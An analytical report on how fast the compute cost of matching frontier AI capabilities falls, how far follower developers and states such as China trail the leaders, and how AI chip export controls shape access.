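Both methods lack good data. Many companies don't publish their training compute, and tests of ability soon become too easy to tell good models apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem by combining many tests into a single scale of ability, which lets researchers compare old and new models that were never given the same test.

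A developer that trains on cleaner or better-chosen text also needs less compute for the same result, and Ho thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress may be progress in data.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

For some years the standard estimate came from a 2024 paper by Ho and others. They fitted an equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given result had fallen about threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the period. The paper covers only pretraining, and its data ends before developers began training models to reason at length. It also treats all developers as having equally good methods on any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this error means the true rate could be as much as nine times slower, although Whitfill's own estimate, made with two colleagues, was also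 threefold a year.

Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues' main method gives an a of 6, and two other analyses of the data give 10 and 20. The highest well-known figure comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates an a of 16 or about 60, depending on the averaging method.

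Scher's figures are higher partly because they measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute that others need to match a capability falls once one developer has reached it. In a 2024 paper, Ho tried to measure how much methods had improved in general. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the capability is possible, may know how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the earlier model's outputs. Scher also counts improvements made after pretraining.

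The difference between 16 and 60 is mostly noise. Scher fits a separate line for each of several scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For most scores, the line implies that the required compute falls about 8- to 26-fold a year. At a score of 45, it appears to fall 30,000-fold a year, but that estimate rests on six models released within seven months. Without that score, Scher's weighted average drops from 57 to about 25. The median, 16, is much less sensitive to such outliers.

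In an even more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving fivefold every month, it would rise more than 200-million-fold in a year.

One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that its results depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the analysis without those models and got 44× and 16× per year, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader also objected that developers may tune newer models to do well on tests, which exaggerates progress. Still, the reader expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about thirteenfold in the following year, and agreed that 3× per year was too low an estimate for catch-up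 progress.

The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters if h is 1.35.

| Estimate | What it covers | a | Years for a thousandfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 3.3 |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training | 10 | 2.7 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2.2 |
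| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57 | 1.6 |

For a state that wants to match an existing capability, catch-up is the relevant measure, and an a of 10 to 20 seems a sensible working estimate. Scher, after considering other evidence, expects 20. But the exact value is very uncertain. Ho gives an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50, so a thousandfold fall could take anywhere from less than two years to seven.

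Ho cites an estimate that early training to make models reason at length before answering improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. But these models also use more compute every time someone runs them, which the cost formula does not include. A state might therefore be able to afford to train such a model but not to offer it to millions of people.

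### What Anthropic's figures add

Most estimates of algorithmic progress rely on outsiders' guesses about how much compute the leading companies use. Kaplan, of Anthropic, writes that these guesses have typically been too high and that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. The best evidence for this is the company's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that this figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

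An older disclosure supports the same conclusion. In a note that Willison (2025) published in March, Anthropic put the cost of training Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic said then that future models would be much bigger, but more than a year later most of its new models were still trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

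Like OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's models have become more capable with almost no change in pretraining error. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of a capability index. Some of these gains may have come from using more compute for reinforcement learning rather than from greater efficiency.

If outsiders have overestimated compute, their estimates of a are probably wrong too, but the direction depends on which models they got wrong. If the first model to reach some level took less compute than they thought, later models improved on it by less, and the true a is lower than estimated. If they overestimated the later models instead, the true a is higher. Scher tried to limit this problem by using only the more reliable compute estimates, which excluded many of the leading companies' models.

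Past values of *a* may also be too low for the years ahead. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports an outside assessment that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI systems do more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

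### Do small developers get the same gains?

The cost formula uses the same value of a for everyone. Several researchers have argued that this is a mistake, because some of the most important methods work well only in large training runs.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides algorithmic advances into two kinds. A compute-independent advance saves about the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. A compute-dependent advance does little in a small run, or even makes the model worse, but saves a lot of compute in a large one. The paper measures both by compute-equivalent gain, the compute the old method needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it.

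The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is an example of a compute-dependent advance. Older designs such as the LSTM read a text one token at a time. A transformer compares every token with the others and can process them all at once. The comparisons add a lot of computation for a small model, but parallel processing makes much better use of a large number of chips. In the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the basic version took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match a translation system that had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹, more than 20 times as much. A larger version did about as well as a group of models that had taken 50 times as much compute.

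Sanderson and colleagues tested a few methods on small language models. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of 3.5. Compute-dependent advances made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. Josephson (2025), a co-author of that paper, estimates in the article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain so far.

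Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with more detailed experiments. They trained small models while changing one component at a time, and found that most changes since 2017 saved less than half of the compute. They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes a larger run.

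If this trend continues up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the total gain over the LSTM is about 3,360-fold. Two compute-dependent changes, the transformer and the correction that led to the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over a decade is only about twentyfold, which is less than the gain from better hardware and corresponds to an a of about 1.35. If h were also 1.35, a thousandfold fall in cost would take more than eleven years.

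A small state with even a modest cluster can make good use of the transformer and the other advances that Gundlach and colleagues studied, because the amounts of compute involved are small. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 25 seconds, and a thousand H100s perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about nine hours.

DeepSeek's V3 model is another example. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a weaker chip than the H100. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s and performed no better. Two thousand H800s could complete DeepSeek's run in about two months. Josephson observes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent, so about 2,000 chips were evidently enough to benefit from them.

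Small developers are more likely to miss out on future methods that save much compute only near the frontier. In an invented example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a method that might save 10 per cent of the compute in a 10²⁰ FLOP run but make a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. Such methods also become less useful for a fixed capability over time, because the runs needed to reach it get smaller and each new method therefore saves less. The cost of an old capability could then fall more slowly each year even while the leading companies make rapid progress.

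How serious this is depends on how much progress comes from compute-dependent methods. Ho finds Gundlach and colleagues' argument plausible but notes that their experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so their results for large runs rest on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also didn't test better data or reinforcement learning. Ho thinks better data is a more convincing explanation for the past year's progress, since capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. A small developer could also benefit from better data if it could get access to it.

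### How much compute it takes to find a new method

A state that wants to invent its own methods also needs compute for research, and researchers disagree about how much. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI examines 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimates how many operations it took to develop each one and how fast the hardware was, then considers which ones researchers could still have developed under strict limits on compute.

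About half of the algorithmic innovations studied would have been possible even if no project could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or more than eight H100s. Training GPT-2 took about 10²¹ FLOP, based on a comparison in Transformer. Eight H100s fit in one server and could do that computation in under four days. At $2.60 an hour each, renting them for a year costs about $180,000, which a university department might be able to afford.

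Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But half of the innovations may provide much less than half of the benefit. If a few methods account for most of the progress, as Gundlach and colleagues find, the effect of such limits depends heavily on whether those methods can be developed with little compute. The compute required for the most compute-intensive innovations is also doubling every year.

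The transformer suggests that inventing a method can take little compute even if the method helps mainly in large runs. The larger of the two original versions took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, which eight H100s could do in about two hours. Its inventors must have used several times that on experiments, but probably still less than it took to train GPT-2.

Research may need large experiments because it is hard to know which ideas will work. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer that can run only small experiments may therefore adopt methods that fail in a large run, or reject ones that would have succeeded. This helps explain why OpenAI used more of its research compute for experiments than for final training runs.

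Davidson objects that researchers can often predict large-scale results from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though only a few companies can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is enough to show whether a compute-dependent method works, but far more than most independent researchers have.

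A state could afford experiments of that size. Renting 300 H100s for a year costs about $7 million at $2.60 an hour per chip. But OpenAI could have run almost 3,000 such experiments at once if half of its chips at the end of 2025 were available for research and training. When most ideas fail, a developer that can test thousands of them will find more that work. A state with a few hundred chips can still make useful discoveries, especially if its researchers choose their experiments well, but it can't expect to keep up with a leading company across the whole field.

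Compute may become even more important for research as AI systems take over more of the other work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools make engineering 1.6 times as fast but speed up overall progress by only 15 to 20 per cent, partly because researchers still have to wait for compute to run experiments. AI systems that do research would also need chips to run on, so a state with many chips could run more of them.

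### How methods spread between states and what secrecy changes

Most states can use methods that others have invented instead of inventing their own. The transformer spread through a published paper. Developers have also described many later methods in detail, which is why Barnett could identify 36 of them in two models. Other users of a method don't need the compute that went into inventing it.

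Design advances also spread through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. To run one, users need to know how its parts fit together, so its design becomes public along with its parameters. They can then copy the design, test changes to it or train the model further. The download doesn't reveal the data or the failed experiments behind the model, so a state that wants to train its own successor still has a lot to work out.

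Engineers who have worked on large training runs have some of the missing knowledge. They know which problems to expect and which promising ideas have already failed, and they can take that experience to a new employer. A state with too few chips to attract these engineers may do better to send its own researchers to work abroad, if enough of them come back.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the term "drafting" for the ways Chinese developers benefit from following close behind American ones. They read blog posts about promising techniques, hear about ideas from people in the industry, and copy efficiency gains that US companies have already proved. They can also buy specialised datasets and training tasks that become much cheaper a few months after the leading companies pay for them. Some methods may also reach them through espionage.

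ChinaTalk puts the Chinese developers about six to seven months behind US companies and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting (benefiting from the leaders' work). Distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, accounts for most of the difference. The second figure relies on an estimate that the US companies' sixteenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of about 13 months. That estimate assumes both sides have equally good methods, so if methods stopped spreading, the Chinese developers would probably fall more than 14 months behind.

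The leading companies are becoming more secretive about their methods. When the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's internal research, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the removed information could accelerate other AI developers. McCandlish defended the decision, saying publication could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and acknowledged that the removal made METR's work harder to check.

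When a leading company keeps its best training methods secret, outsiders need more compute to match its models. Suppose the company's methods become ten times more efficient each year, while the methods available to outsiders become only five times more efficient. After two years, an outsider needs four times as much compute as the company to train an equally good model. The outsider's costs still fall quickly, but a state that based its budget on the company's efficiency would have far fewer chips than it needed.

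How long such a difference lasts depends on how much the most open developer near the frontier publishes. If Chinese companies continue to release strong models and describe how they trained them, other states can use methods that are perhaps a year behind the best, even if US companies keep theirs secret. Researchers elsewhere can also rediscover a secret method, and Barnett's results suggest that this often takes little compute. Methods would spread much more slowly if the leading Chinese developers also kept theirs secret. For now, useful Chinese innovations, many of them in efficiency, also spread to US companies, according to ChinaTalk.

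Companies can also keep a method secret while revealing that it exists. AI companies usually keep figures about their training compute to themselves, but IT之家 reports that McCandlish considered Anthropic's disclosure worth the harm to its competitive position. Other developers now know that a leading model can be trained with so little compute, though the disclosure doesn't explain how. Knowing that it is possible may persuade some governments to pay for the research needed to work out the method.

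## Why leading states can stay ahead while entry gets cheaper

Better algorithms and cheaper chips help the richest developers as well as everyone else. A state that could not afford to train a model like GPT-4 in 2023 may be able to afford one now, but OpenAI has used the same improvements to train much better models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) offers a simple model of how access can widen while the leaders stay ahead.

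### From spending to performance

In their model, a developer decides how much money to spend on compute for a training run. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, and the developer's algorithms determine how well the resulting AI model performs. In an extended version of the paper, Pilz and colleagues write these steps as:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

The investment i is in dollars, the compute budget b is in operations, and the performance p is a measurable result such as accuracy on a test. The function f_h improves as chips get cheaper, and f_a improves as algorithms get better. Together they make up compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for a given investment.

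The access effect is the fall in the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which lets more developers reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is the rise in the performance that every developer, including the richest, gets from a given budget.

Suppose a leader spends $180 million on a training run and a follower spends $1.8 million. At 2026 prices, that buys them about 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively. Suppose also that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40 on an ability scale, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A hundredfold gain in compute efficiency then raises the score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute.

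| | Leader's score | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 40 |
| After a hundredfold efficiency gain, with the same spending | 80 | 60 |
| After the same gain, if the leader also spends ten times as much | 90 | 60 |

The follower has reached the leader's old level, but the leader is still at least 20 points ahead. The time the follower needs to get there depends on the spending ratio and on the yearly gains in algorithms (a) and in computing per dollar (h):

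lag in years = ln (leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) / ln (a × h)

If a = 3 and h = 1.35, a hundredfold difference in spending amounts to a lag of 3.3 years. Raising a to 10 shortens the lag to 1.8 years.

This assumes that spending stays constant, but it has grown. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, nearly a threefold increase each year. If the leader triples its spending each year and the follower's stays the same, the lag grows by about nine months a year when a is 3 and by five months a year when a is 10. The follower's models keep improving, but the follower takes longer each year to match the leader's newest models.

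The model also assumes that all developers get the same efficiency gains and can use only the AI models they train themselves. Secret methods and custom chips give the leader an extra advantage, while access to other developers' AI models helps the follower.

### When a lead keeps its value

A lead in performance is valuable as long as better performance remains useful. Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that appears once a model passes some level of performance. A large investor reaches it first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By the time the others reach it, the large investor has newer capabilities that nobody else has.

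A small lead can matter a lot when all that matters is beating an opponent. In algorithmic trading, a slight speed advantage can decide who profits. Parts of the competition between states probably work the same way. An intelligence service that finds a software flaw a week before its rival can exploit or fix it first, even if the two services' AI models score nearly the same on tests.

The lead matters much less when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a hundred times the compute would now barely improve them. A ceiling can also be practical. For example, a voice-controlled device that accepts only a fixed set of commands does not benefit from understanding rarer words. Efficiency gains then help only the followers, who catch up because the leader cannot usefully improve any further.

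A leader can still dominate after others have caught up in performance, because it may have tied customers to its products or may run more copies of its model. A state with a hundred times as many chips can run about a hundred times as many copies of an equally good model, which would help it search software for flaws or analyse satellite images.

### When a fixed level is dangerous

Some capabilities are dangerous at a fixed level, no matter how far ahead the leader is. Suppose a model with a score of 60 could reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. The leader in the example has such a model today. The follower will have one in 1.8 to 3.3 years, and a group that can spend only $18,000 will have one in 3.5 to 6.6 years. The leader may have reached a score of 100 by then, but that would not stop the group from training its own model.

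The leader's advantage in this case is time. If the leader tests its models well enough, it learns about the danger first and can use its better models to prepare. In cybersecurity, those models could find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model, which still might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

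For the most dangerous capabilities, a government has to ask how long others will take to reach the dangerous level and whether its defences will be ready by then. A growing lead over rivals is a poor measure of its safety and might even encourage complacency, because more actors keep gaining access to these capabilities while the lead grows.

### The "meek models" argument

MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a developer whose spending grows exponentially will eventually have little advantage over a "meek" one whose budget never grows. In their main example, both start with a $1,000 training run and benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, but only the leader's spending grows, by a factor of 3.57 a year.

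Their conclusion follows from the shape of the scaling law. In the version they use, a model's prediction error is:

L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

C is compute, adjusted for better algorithms. No amount of it can bring the error below 1.7, so both developers approach the same floor, and the leader just gets close to it sooner. The first $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOP, and the gap between the two after t years is:

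gap = 1,070 × [(3.92ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8) and the leader's grows 14-fold (3.92 × 3.57). The gap is widest after 3.3 years.

| Years | Leader's spending on one run | Meek developer's spending | Gap in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
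| 20 | $110 trillion | $1,000 | 0.01 |

The leader's spending can't follow this path for 20 years, because it would reach $110 trillion, about what the whole world produces in a year. This limit does little to weaken the conclusion, since a leader that has to stop increasing its spending is easier to catch. The timing of the peak is less certain, because with an older scaling law the gap peaks after about ten years instead of three.

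A bigger problem is that prediction error measures too little of what a model can do. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same pretraining error as GPT-4o but was much more capable, largely because of reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their argument holds for models trained this way, because such models can learn skills beyond imitating human text.

Their own data gives the argument mixed support. They compared the best models on the market with the best that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, and the gap on a test of knowledge and reasoning had narrowed sharply. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or even growing. The evidence that states can catch up is therefore stronger for running good models cheaply than for training them.

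In a follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the same group accepts that whether the gap closes depends on how ability is measured. They prove that it always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if performance grows more slowly, roughly, than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by just 2 per cent when compute goes from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

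They illustrate this with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The leading models' horizon doubles every seven months in their example. A meek developer keeps spending what GPT-4 cost to train, and benefits only from better hardware and algorithms, so it moves along the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. Their constants give the following figures, which illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast:

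| Years after GPT-4 | Measure | Leading model | Meek model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Time horizon | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 5 | Success on four-hour tasks | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | Time horizon | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |
| 10 | Success on four-hour tasks | 99.9% | 92% |

By the tenth year, a government can use either model for four-hour tasks, but it needs the leading model to delegate a project that would take a person seven years.

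Under both Pilz and colleagues' model and the MIT argument, followers should catch up where performance has a ceiling, and the leader should stay ahead where it has none. They differ on how many important capabilities have a ceiling. Chess had one for practical purposes, since any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. Scientific research probably has no ceiling, because there is no obvious point at which better performance stops being useful.

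### How far behind the followers are

Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of how far such models trail the frontier also help show where China stands. The table combines an Epoch AI estimate cited by Fogelson and colleagues with figures from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

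| Period or date | Estimate by | Models | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Leading open-weight models | 6–10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, on average | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight models | 3–6 months |
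| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM 5.3 | 6–7 months |

The British and American agencies disagree about the same DeepSeek model, so part of the variation comes from the choice of tests. CAISI found that the model nearly matched the best US models in mathematics but was much weaker in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. CAISI also found that the gap between the US and China was widening, but The Decoder points out that the agency probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows a steady gap. A lag of four to eight months with no clear trend seems the best summary.

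Rankings taken just after a follower releases a model make the follower look better than it is. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third in the world in July 2026. By September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Chinese developers have stayed this close to leading US developers with far less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The ratio is similar for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1, which came out a few months earlier, took 4 × 10²⁵.

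With a at 10 and h at 1.35, a tenfold difference in spending should put the follower about 11 months behind. The measured lag is shorter, so followers must be making up part of the difference somehow. Epoch AI considers three possibilities. Followers might invent better methods, but the leaders can run more experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Followers might copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can also copy theirs, and a copied method still takes months to put into a new model. The third possibility is distillation, training on the outputs of a stronger model, which mostly helps the developer that is behind. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If it narrows the gap to about threefold, the formula gives a lag of about five months, which is within the measured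 range. The match is rough because the companies' budgets cover much more than training, but it suggests that the followers' position depends heavily on access to the leaders' models.

Recent scores also fit the point about measures with a ceiling. A government that looked only at LiveBench, a test with a maximum score of 100, would conclude that the American lead had almost gone. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the test fell from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent by October, when Anthropic scored 83.4 and DeepSeek 81.1. In late November, the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index and the best Chinese one scored 47, though the firm had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

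None of this shows that a truly meek developer can keep up, because the Chinese companies' spending has grown along with the frontier. Epoch AI thinks their lag has stayed fairly constant because this spending has kept the compute gap from changing much. A state that made a single large investment and then stopped would fall further behind than they have. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese companies' lag could also grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals and US companies make distillation harder.

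### Why efficiency can raise spending

DeepSeek matched Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI argued that more efficient algorithms would probably increase total spending on compute, though many commentators expected demand for AI chips to fall.

Leading states can stay ahead partly because of the performance effect, in which better algorithms get more out of every operation and so make a very large training run a more attractive investment. The main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 had this effect, and Epoch AI expected them to work at larger scales too. Cheaper AI can also raise total spending on AI, because it replaces other things that businesses pay for, above all human work. If the price halves, total spending rises by half if customers use three times as much, but falls by a quarter if they use only one and a half times as much.

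Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily buyers switch to something when it gets cheaper relative to the alternatives. If the elasticity is above 1 for AI, a fall in price increases AI's share of total spending. Epoch AI warns against treating the Jevons paradox as a general law, as many people do. The paradox is the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Greater efficiency has often increased water use, for example, but better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved fuel.

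The history of computing shows that the effect can also stop. Computers' share of the economy grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000 as they became vastly cheaper. That share then fell even though computers kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people who wanted one already had one. Spending on AI compute has so far followed the pre-2000 pattern, growing more than a thousandfold while algorithms have become much more efficient. This rules out the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth.

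How long the growth lasts depends on what AI can do. If AI remained at the level of a good chatbot, demand would level off and further efficiency gains would save money. If AI could replace most human workers, companies might spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. Wages are about 60 per cent of US economic output, while all computing hardware was 0.6 per cent when Epoch AI wrote in 2025, so spending could then grow a hundredfold.

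If the rebound is strong, the cost of matching the frontier rises for a state trying to catch up, partly because AI is getting more efficient. The state must also bid for chips against companies with growing budgets, and this competition may be why rental prices rose in early 2026. Catching up would be easier in a saturated market, where the leaders have less reason to outspend the state.

### Whether AI research by AI widens the lead

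A leader can also use its best models to find further efficiency gains. Its methods would then improve faster than everyone else's, and its lead could grow even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI called this a wildcard and said the gains so far were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the best data on how much research AI agents can do on their own. It estimates that in October, the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The results depend heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

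The median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of compute a day at list prices, so a hundred such researchers would use about $88 million worth a year. The top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, an advantage that a state renting them doesn't have. A small national laboratory could therefore afford the researchers but struggle to give them as much AI help as OpenAI's researchers have.

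The gains in OpenAI's overall progress are harder to see. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the rise in success rates may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over to AI agents. People still come up with most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex.

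Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's position may be changing quickly. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

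The wait for chips to run experiments may also matter more over time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. That would favour the developers with the most chips.

Recent growth in model capability gives a rough estimate of how much AI agents might extend the lead. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian outlet iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's own estimate for frontier models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. If AI agents caused the whole difference and followers got none of the benefit, the leader would gain about two months on them every year. The real effect could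 be smaller, because the two figures cover different periods and followers have agents too. A Chinese developer can use models that are only months behind the best, but with a tenth of the compute it can run far fewer of them.

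## How AI chips spread to more states and what export controls have changed

Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, partly because the United States restricts the sale of AI chips to China through export controls. These rules require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on the licences. The rules also cover many goods made abroad with American technology, so BIS can control chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

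Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so. A state that wants more compute can buy chips legally, rent them in another country, smuggle them or make its own. China does all four and is the main target of the export controls, so most of the evidence comes from there.

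### Legal sales

For most rich countries, price and waiting times limit purchases of AI chips more than US law does. China can legally buy only weaker chips, and Nvidia has designed some for that market. The most important was the H20, which went on sale in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS began to require a licence for them in April 2025. Together they had the arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s, so China paid more than $80,000 per H100-equivalent for the chips alone, over twice what the whole Nusajaya site cost for the same computing performance. (The H20 is better value for inference, because its memory is fast.)

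The United States allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted imports. The Trump administration also decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). TIME reports that Chinese customs officials initially blocked the H200 chips. Nvidia has since stopped selling them to China.

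Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). Most of these chips were probably weak, judging by their price. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from China in the three months to October. If it made as much in each quarter of the first half, its average price in China was about $7,000 per chip, compared with roughly $40,000 for its B300. IDC did not say which models it counted or whether it included smuggled chips.

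### Renting chips in other countries

In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not specify whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. Its older guidance suggested that it did not, since a cloud provider ships nothing to its customer. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top importers of AI chips.

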